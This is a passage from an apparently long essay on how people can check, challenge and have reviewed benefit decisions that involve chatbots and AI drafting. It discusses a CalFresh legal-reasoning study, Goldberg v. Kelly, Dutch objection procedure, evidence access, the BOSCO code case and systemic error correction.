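5. The office checks the new text against the locked one before sending it.

The order matters most at the second step. If a model drafts the reasons and the official only signs them, the letter may give reasons that nobody used to make the decision.

Checking can start with Cruz Degante's comparison of amounts against the official record, and dates and names can be compared the same way. The software can also hold back any letter that omits the result, the rule, the deadline or a fact the official relied on. These checks would not catch a change from "must" to "may", a missing "not", or an invented extra reason such as "and because you have other income".

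To find those mistakes, the office can have a second model, which hasn't seen the locked reasons, list every fact, condition and instruction in the letter. Ordinary software then compares the list with the locked reasons. If the reasons contain "1,900 in the latest month" and the letter has "1,900 a month", the comparison should show that the period has changed. The office can also feed the listed income into the rules engine to see whether it still gives 320. The second model will make mistakes too, so staff need to read a sample of letters themselves, including some with planted errors.

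People who receive such letters should also take part in the testing. An office could give volunteers a notice and payslips that don't match it, and count how many find the discrepancy. The office would learn more from this than from asking whether the letter was clear, since most people would probably call the vague notice clear too.

It seems best to send both versions, with the plain one first and the official's reasons underneath, because it would be unfair to hold someone to a text they never saw. When the applicant asks a follow-up question, the chatbot should answer from the locked reasons and pass anything they don't cover to the official. If the applicant replies that the 1,900 included a bonus, the chatbot should record the reply as a possible challenge rather than defend the decision.

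For a decision as simple as the supplement, the office may not need a model. A template with blanks for the income, the sum and the deadline would produce the longer notice every time, with no risk of an invented reason. A model is more useful for rewording when the reasons run to several pages or the applicant reads another language.

### Testing reasons against the law

Checking the wording shows only that the letter matches the official's reasons, which may not support the decision. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system to test whether the reasons given support decisions about CalFresh, California's version of the federal food aid programme. When a county grants, refuses or stops this benefit, it must send a notice explaining why.

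The researchers first had OpenAI's o1, now an old language model, translate California's CalFresh regulations into logical rules, each with a reference to its source. One rule makes a household ineligible if its gross income is above the limit for its size. They then took 50 appeal decisions from the state's public register, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. From each decision, they reconstructed the facts of the case, the outcome and the county's stated reason. The model translated the stated reason into the same logical form as the rules.

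The last step uses a solver, a program that looks for contradictions, instead of a language model. The solver checks whether the rules, the facts, the stated reason and the outcome can all be true together. If they can't, it identifies a small set of rules that conflict with the rest, so the office can find the relevant regulation.

One of the cases involves a man in San Diego who lived alone. The county stopped his benefit in 2020 because his gross income exceeded the limit for one person. He earned $728.11 a month at a shop and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41. The solver found no contradiction. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla changed the outcome to "eligible" but kept the reason the same, the solver found a contradiction and identified the income regulation.

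They did the same with all 50 cases, which gave 50 real outcomes and 50 reversed ones:

| Category | Errors on real outcomes | Errors on reversed outcomes | Score for naming the right regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student status | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.64 |
| Income | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.51 |
| Residency | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.79 |
| Citizenship | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.83 |
| Resources | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.72 |

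These figures imply an error rate of 2%, though Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report an overall accuracy of 97.7%. All the errors concern student status, where the error rate is 10%.

The system was much less precise about which regulation was at issue. The score in the last column combines precision and recall in the same way as the score in the benchmark of answers about British public services. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the solver consistently included the right regulation among those it named, so the low scores must come mostly from extra ones. If the right one was always included, the score of 0.51 for income cases means a precision of 0.51 ÷ (2 − 0.51) = 0.34, so only about one in three of the named regulations was right. An applicant would find such a list confusing, though a lawyer could work with it.

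The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. With ten cases in a category, a tool that failed on 26% of real notices would still get all ten right about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The reversed cases were also easy. "Your income is too high, so you qualify" is a contradiction any careful reader would notice, whereas real notices are more likely to cite last year's limit or leave out an exception. The abstract refers to violations of statutory requirements, but the researchers created the failing cases by reversing the outcome. The study therefore doesn't show how many of California's real notices are unlawful, or whether the system could find them.

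The test had other limits. Each case depended on a single regulation, which is simpler than much of benefit law. The same model translated both the regulations and the stated reasons, so if it misread a term the same way twice, the solver would detect no conflict. The reasons also came from hearing decisions, which probably set them out more clearly than the counties' letters did. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that they haven't tried the system in a working office and that it can't capture rules that depend on judgement.

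A county could still run such a check before it sends a notice, whether a person, a rules engine or a language model made the decision. Even an imperfect check would be worth having if it stopped some letters whose reasons don't support the result, as long as staff didn't treat a pass as proof that a letter was good. The San Diego reason passed even though the quoted sentence contains no figures. The hearing record gives two income limits for one person, $1,354 in general and $2,082 for some households, and the man was over both. His complaint was that someone had told him his unemployment benefit wouldn't count, and he couldn't have learned from the quoted sentence that it did.

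A notice can fail the check even when the decision was right. Suppose an office correctly awards 440 but cites a rule for a different benefit. The office should re-examine the file and send a corrected notice, without assuming that the amount has to change. German law often lets an authority supply missing reasons later for much the same purpose.

The reverse mistake is more dangerous for the applicant. The longer notice at the start of this section would pass, because an income of 1,900 does lead to an award of 320 under the formula. The solver would accept the 1,900 without checking it, as the rules engine did.

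## Challenging a decision and having it reviewed

The applicant compares the letter with the payslips, sees that 1,900 was one month's pay, and types into the benefits office's chat, "That's wrong, I only got 1,900 once." The chatbot apologises for any confusion and explains the formula again. Whether the applicant gets the correct 440 depends on whether anyone treats that message as a challenge, and then on what the reviewer looks at.

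### An American and a European model

Most of the safeguards that matter here are older than AI. The classic American case is the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City residents on welfare sued because officials had stopped their payments, or were about to, without a hearing. The city then introduced a procedure in which a caseworker discussed any doubts with the recipient and a supervisor sent a letter with reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and could send a written statement but not appear in person. If the senior official agreed with the supervisor, the payments stopped at once, and a full hearing came only afterwards. The Court ruled this unconstitutional because recipients must be able to put their case in person before the payments stop.

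Under the Dutch General Administrative Law Act, someone who disagrees with a decision must normally object to the authority that made it before going to court, and objecting is free.

| Step | *Goldberg* hearing | Dutch objection |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Detailed reasons before the payments stop | Reasons, and information on how to object |
| Time limit | Seven days, which the Court accepted in general but not for every case | Six weeks |
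| Reaching a person | An oral hearing before the person who decides | A hearing, with some exceptions |
| The file | The recipient learns the evidence and can question witnesses | The person can inspect the file for at least a week before the hearing |
| Payment meanwhile | Continues until the hearing | The decision normally stays in force, but a court can suspend it |
| Reviewer | Took no part in the decision under review | The official who took the decision can't decide the objection |
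| Result | A decision based only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, with reasons | Full reconsideration and, if necessary, a new decision |

*Goldberg* protects people who already receive a benefit, so it wouldn't directly help a new applicant. The Court narrowed it in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need. The safeguards in *Goldberg* are still a good checklist for a service that uses AI, since a chatbot can weaken nearly all of them.

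### Starting a challenge

The applicant first has to know that software was involved. Someone who believes an official read the whole chat has little reason to ask what the official saw. A sound notice lists each step in which the office used AI and gives the deadline and a telephone number in the letter itself.

A link to further information is a poor substitute for putting that information in the notice. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. Each read a fictional letter in which their city accused them of illegal holiday letting, warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and referred them to a public register for details of the AI system involved. The interviewers then showed them an information sheet about the system. A few said they wouldn't have looked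 at it otherwise, and some raised concerns about the system only after reading it. Notices are probably failing if challenges almost never mention the chatbot or the summary, even when specialists have found a fault in one of them.

People challenging a decision also need a person to talk to. Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention when a decision is solely automated, but a good service offers it to everyone, on every screen. The participants generally wanted a human reviewer who would listen and could handle unusual situations. One contrasted this with a "nameless bureaucrat who doesn't really deal with my issue". Many also wanted an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge to ask questions for them. They thought individuals could sort out their own cases but would need a group to dispute the AI system itself.

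All 21 participants had at least a bachelor's degree and none faced a real penalty, so people with less education and a real debt may well need more help than this. An office can look for failures in its own records by measuring how long people who type "wrong" or "appeal" wait for a member of staff, and counting how many give up first.

The time limit should run from the day the person receives usable reasons for the decision, and pause while they wait for the file. Seven days is very short for someone who needs an adviser or a translator. It is a warning sign if many challenges are rejected as late, particularly if the same people had complained to the chatbot before the deadline.

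Whether an objection typed to the chatbot counts as an appeal depends on the rules that apply. The federal rules for US food aid define a hearing request as any clear expression, oral or written, that a household wants to appeal or put its case to a higher authority. A message to a state agency's own chatbot could meet that definition. British claimants of Universal Credit can ask for a reconsideration through their online account. Dutch law is stricter. An objection must be in writing and include certain details, and authorities can choose which electronic channels they accept. But they must normally let people correct an objection that fails these requirements before rejecting it, so an office that ignored a complaint in its own chat window would be taking a legal risk.

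An applicant who writes "That's wrong, I only got 1,900 once" may be appealing without using the word "appeal", and a language model that has to guess what the applicant wants will sometimes guess wrong. It is safer for ordinary software to ask, "Do you want us to change this decision?" If the applicant says yes, the software should issue a dated receipt that gives the date of the first message as the date of the challenge. If the applicant doesn't answer, a member of staff should read the message. Some of these messages will be only grumbling, but reading each one takes a few minutes, while a missed appeal costs this applicant 120 every month. To find out how often appeals are missed, staff can search old chats for complaints that never became a case.

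### Access to the evidence

In *Goldberg*, the Court repeated an older principle that the government must disclose its evidence to the person concerned "so that he has an opportunity to show that it is untrue". For the supplement, this means disclosing the chat, the payslips, any AI summary and the facts the official adopted. Disclosure fails if people first see a document at the hearing or receive the summary without the transcript.

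The usual objection to disclosure is privacy, because a file may contain information about other people. In the Dutch scenario, an anonymous neighbour may have reported the flat. The office can usually hide a name and still disclose the allegation, while the reviewer sees the whole file. This works less well if the allegation itself reveals who made it. The reviewer then has to decide how much the person challenging the decision needs to know to answer it.

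Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that lawmakers and researchers have concentrated on explaining decisions and neglected access to evidence. The paper distinguishes five ways in which a challenge can fail:

1. Opacity: the person doesn't know why the decision went against them.
2. Explanation without evidence: the applicant reads "income: 1,900" but can't see the message it came from.
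3. Evidence without a forum: they have the message and the payslips, but nobody will hear the case.
4. A forum without standards: the reviewer hears the case but has no criteria for deciding it.
5. Standards without remedies: the reviewer agrees with the applicant, and the payment stays at 320.

Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas such as hiring, housing, health care and government benefits. Of the 120 that had been resolved, people with at least partial access to the evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 (93%), and people without access succeeded in one of 11 (9%). Another count in the same paper gives one of 13 for people without access. That single success came after a public outcry over mass lockouts from California's unemployment benefits. Among people with access, the quality of the explanation they had received made almost no difference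 to whether they succeeded.

The gap is too wide to be chance, even with so few cases in one group, but it doesn't show that access caused the success. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and people who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong may drop their claims. Defendants often settle when the evidence looks damaging. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong, in which case the claim's strength would explain both the access and the success. Stewart acknowledges these selection effects and describes the finding as diagnostic, not causal.

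Stewart also did all the coding alone, which adds to the problem. Recoding 50 cases two weeks later gave the same answer on access 94% of the time, which shows consistency, but a second person might have classified some cases differently. Under an important rule for borderline cases, Stewart counted claimants as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. Well-argued cases were therefore more likely to be counted as having access, and they are also more likely to win.

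Of the 28 cases without access, 17 were still unresolved, compared with 31 of the 140 others, which suggests that disputes over evidence may cause delay. All six cases against online platforms failed despite full access because a US statute largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and evidence doesn't help when the law won't recognise the claim. The case for disclosure by a benefits office doesn't depend on the 93% figure, because an applicant needs the message to show that the chatbot misread it.

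### Errors that lie outside the model

An office might explain the model instead of providing the file. Two papers from 2026 show why this often won't help. Many explanation methods change the inputs slightly and record how the output changes. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes a loan applicant who learns that asking for more money would have made approval more likely. This odd result suggests that the model makes mistakes about people like the applicant, but this refusal could still be right.

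They identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade decision makers to reverse a decision by their own standards: equally good models disagree about the person, a recorded fact is wrong and correcting it would change the result, or the decision maker overlooked a fact that would have outweighed the rest. The recorded income of 1,900 is wrong, and the words "usually 1,450" are arguably an overlooked fact. Neither problem would appear in an explanation of how the software treats an income of 1,900.

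Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reach a similar conclusion about statements such as "your loan would have been approved if your income were $5,000 higher". They find such statements an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. The statements are better suited to helping someone get a different decision next time than to overturning the last one. An applicant who learns that an average income of 1,600 would have led to 440 still needs the payslips to see that 1,600 is their actual average.

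The people in the Delft interviews reacted in much the same way. Their information sheet listed the factors behind the accusation with a number for each, such as +3.87 for the street code. "Don't give me these numbers," one objected, and asked what they had done wrong. All 21 prioritized knowing why the system had flagged them. Those who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how it worked, because they didn't see how they could use the information.

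### Rerunning a decision with changed inputs

Stewart's main proposal would let anyone who receives an adverse decision ask, within 30 days, to use a test copy of the version of the system that decided their case. They could change the inputs up to 50 times and see the results, but not the inner workings. If the organisation hadn't kept that version, this would count against it. In an invented example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when the pass mark is 0.60. Changing the graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71, and the employer then has to justify the difference. Huang and Grote also favour letting people ask a limited number of questions that they choose themselves.

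Rerunning the supplement's rules engine would achieve little. The applicant could enter 1,600 and get 440, but the formula in the letter already gives that answer. A rerun could expose a badly encoded rule, for instance if an income of 1,200 didn't produce the full 600, but it couldn't show that the income figure of 1,900 was wrong.

The applicant could also rerun the chatbot, entering the original sentence, "usually 1,450, but 1,900 last month", and then the same facts in reverse order. If the chatbot recorded 1,900 for the first version and 1,450 for the second, the cause might be word order or chance, because a language model's output can vary from one run to the next. Suppose this one records 1,900 in 30% of runs and 1,450 in the rest, whatever the order. Single runs of the two versions would then differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Running each version 25 times would use up all 50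 attempts, but if the chatbot recorded 1,900 in 24 runs of one version and 3 of the other, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

The test also requires the supplier to keep the old model running. Stewart's rule on missing versions would make the office bear the risk that the supplier doesn't, which seems fair because the office chose the product. Even a clear result would prove only that the chatbot is unreliable, while the payslips prove what the applicant earned and take a minute to check. Reruns are more useful where no document can settle the matter, such as when software scores a person's credibility or risk of fraud.

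One objection is that people would use reruns to learn which answers bring in more money. Stewart replies that the limit of 50 makes this difficult, and proposes that only licensed representatives be allowed to test fraud-detection systems. The supplement's formula is already public, so there is nothing to hide in that case. Organisations could also cheat by making the test copy behave better than the real one, as some carmakers did with their cars in emissions tests. Unannounced inspections would give some protection against this.

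The other main objection is cost. Stewart expects few requests, because only about 4% of American consumers with active credit dispute their credit reports each year, and handling a dispute costs $5 to $10. But handling a request would probably cost more than that, because it requires maintaining an old AI model. People would also need help choosing what to change. Stewart suggests standard sets of tests that run automatically and publicly funded services that help with the rest.

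### Access to the system itself

When a dispute is about the software's rules, a reviewer or court may need to examine the system. The leading European example is BOSCO, a conventional program that Spain uses to decide who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. An electricity company enters the customer's details, and the program shows a green or red flag without giving reasons. The company has to follow the flag.

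Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, asked for the source code in 2018. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* reports that in 2019 the foundation revealed errors that had kept eligible people from getting the discount. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and the test results, but not the code, and two courts agreed that the code could stay secret.

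Spain's highest court, the Tribunal Supremo, took the opposite view in *Sentencia 1119/2025* (2025), which gives Civio a right to the code so that it can check whether the program follows the law. The state had argued that the program was only a tool and that the courts could already review each decision it led to. It feared that attackers would find unknown weaknesses in the code and use them to reach records of people's income, disabilities or experience of domestic violence. The state also relied on its copyright.

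The judges accepted that copyright applied and that the security risks were real, but held that these interests must be weighed against the public's right to information and can't automatically exclude it. They noted that designers can generally foresee security risks and build a stronger system. Another reason they gave for disclosure was that the program granted or denied social rights without giving reasons. Civio (2025) welcomed the ruling as a precedent for public algorithms, but it still didn't have the code at the end of the year, seven years after asking for it.

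This route is too slow for someone who is short of money now, and it is less useful for language models. The source code of a program like BOSCO contains the rules it applies, whereas a language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read as rules. A court would usually learn more from the instructions the office gave the model, the record of what it produced and the results of tests. In the applicant's case, a court could read the engine's code perfectly and still find nothing wrong.

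### Payment during the review

*Goldberg* depended on what happens to people while they wait for a decision. Stopping welfare during a dispute can deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live", and someone trying to find money for food has little time to challenge the agency. The city argued that it would have to pay ineligible people until their hearings and could rarely recover the money. The Court acknowledged this cost but thought the city could limit it by holding hearings quickly and using its staff well.

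Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying money it had never owed. He also predicted that officials would investigate new applicants for longer, because removing them later would be harder. This second objection is serious because longer investigations would shift the hardship from current recipients to people still waiting for a first payment. An office would have to monitor waiting times for new claims to see whether this was happening.

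For the supplement, the office should at least keep paying the undisputed 320, and it shouldn't treat the applicant's acceptance of the money as agreement. If the payslips already make 440 likely, it could pay that provisionally. If the applicant loses after four months, the office will have overpaid 4 × 120 = 480, which it could recover in small instalments or write off. Without the provisional payment, an applicant who is right goes without the same 480 for those four months. If many people withdraw their challenges during the wait, the office should ask them whether they ran out of money or patience.

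Better safeguards can also cause delay. New York was supposed to hold its full hearings within ten working days and decide within another 12, but it conceded in court that it missed these deadlines. A Dutch authority normally has six weeks from the end of the objection period to decide, and can extend this by another six, so an applicant may wait about four months. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) includes published timelines among the conditions for a credible second look. An office can also correct simple errors straight away. If the payslips on file settle the question, an official could award 440 within days, as long as the applicant can continue the challenge if they disagree with the new figure.

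### What the reviewer does

The reviewer should have had no part in the first decision, and shouldn't report to a manager whose results look worse whenever a challenge succeeds. In *Goldberg*, the Court also refused to let a caseworker present the recipient's side, because the caseworker had usually gathered the facts against them. An AI summary of an applicant's account has a similar weakness if the model that wrote it had earlier misread the applicant's income.

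The order in which the reviewer reads the file therefore matters. A sound procedure would go like this:

1. Read the challenge in the applicant's own words.
2. Open the transcript and the payslips, and write down the income for each month before looking at the first official's findings.
3. Speak to the applicant, especially if the documents leave something unclear.
4. Run the rules engine with these facts.
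5. Compare the result with the first decision and find the point at which they diverge.
6. Read the AI summary last, to see whether it misled the official, or leave that to the staff who look for causes.

A reviewer who starts with the summary will tend to look for evidence that fits it. Steps 1 to 4 would take perhaps 20 minutes for the supplement and much longer for an asylum interview. But fewer people need this treatment than were in the original caseload, and they have given the office a reason to look again.

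The reviewer also needs the authority to replace the decision. If they can only send the case back, it may return to an official who sees the same summary. Sending it back makes sense when important evidence is missing, but there should be a deadline. Dutch authorities generally can't leave people worse off for having objected. This rule is sensible for the supplement too, because an applicant who feared losing the 320 might not dare to ask about the missing 120.

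Suppose one reviewer receives only the calculation and the summary, "The applicant earns 1,900 a month". The arithmetic is correct, so the reviewer upholds the award of 320 a month. A second reviewer opens the transcript, finds "usually 1,450, but 1,900 last month", and checks the payslips. The payslips confirm the average of 1,600, so this reviewer awards 440 a month, plus 480 in arrears for the four payments already made (4 × (440 − 320) = 480).

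The first reviewer may have been just as conscientious, but their review left the applicant in a weaker position, because two officials have now confirmed the wrong figure.

A review may seem fair even when it misses errors. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, found that explanations, appeal routes and human intervention all improved people's perceptions of fairness. That is a good reason to provide them, but satisfaction surveys don't measure whether reviewers find errors. An office can test this by planting errors in the cases it gives reviewers, as it can when testing officials. Review letters that repeat the wording of the first decision are a bad sign.

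### Correcting the error everywhere

Besides paying the arrears, the office has to correct the recorded income, or next month's calculation may produce 320 again, which would be Stewart's fifth failure. If it has passed the 1,900 to another agency, it should send a correction. A few Delft participants also wanted compensation for the time they would lose correcting a machine's mistake. This seems reasonable where the shortfall has caused a definite loss, such as a late-rent fee.

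Abiri argues that remedies should fix both the outcome and the rule behind it. The office should therefore ask whether the same fault has affected anyone else, and it can't answer that by counting challenges. If 1,000 of its 10,000 awards are wrong and 5% of the people affected challenge them, it will receive 50 valid challenges. It would also receive 50 if only 100 awards were wrong and half of the people affected challenged them. To tell these situations apart, the office has to check a random sample of awards that nobody has challenged.

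People may not complain because they trust the office, are afraid of drawing attention to themselves or have not noticed the error. A footnote in *Goldberg* quotes the observation that an appeal takes security, awareness, tenacity and ability "which few dependent people have". Chatbot errors may also be most common for people who write in a second language, who may find them hardest to challenge.

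When one challenge is upheld, the office should therefore search for similar errors in other claims. In this case, software can list every claim in which the recorded income equals the latest payslip but differs from the three-month average. Suppose it lists 700 of the 12,000 claims. Staff check all 700 against the payslips, along with a random 300 of the other 11,300. If three of those 300 are wrong, the search probably missed around 110 more errors, and the office needs to widen the search.

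Finding these errors means opening the files of people who never complained, but privacy is a weak reason for leaving the errors in place. The office already holds the files to decide these people's benefits, and data protection law requires it to keep them accurate. Cost is a better objection, but much of it is money the office already owes. Without such a search, a government can keep repeating an error after it has been identified. In Robodebt, tribunal members rejected income averaging in individual cases from 2017, but the government went on using it against other people until 2019.

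People who are owed money should get it without having to appeal. The search will probably also find people who received too much because their income in the latest month was unusually low. If they answered truthfully, the office should be slow to reclaim money that it overpaid because of its own software.

The search must include refusals as well as awards, because payment records alone would miss people who were wrongly refused and never paid. Someone who earned 1,450, 1,450 and 2,800 would have had a recorded income of 2,800 and received nothing, although their average of 1,900 entitled them to 320.
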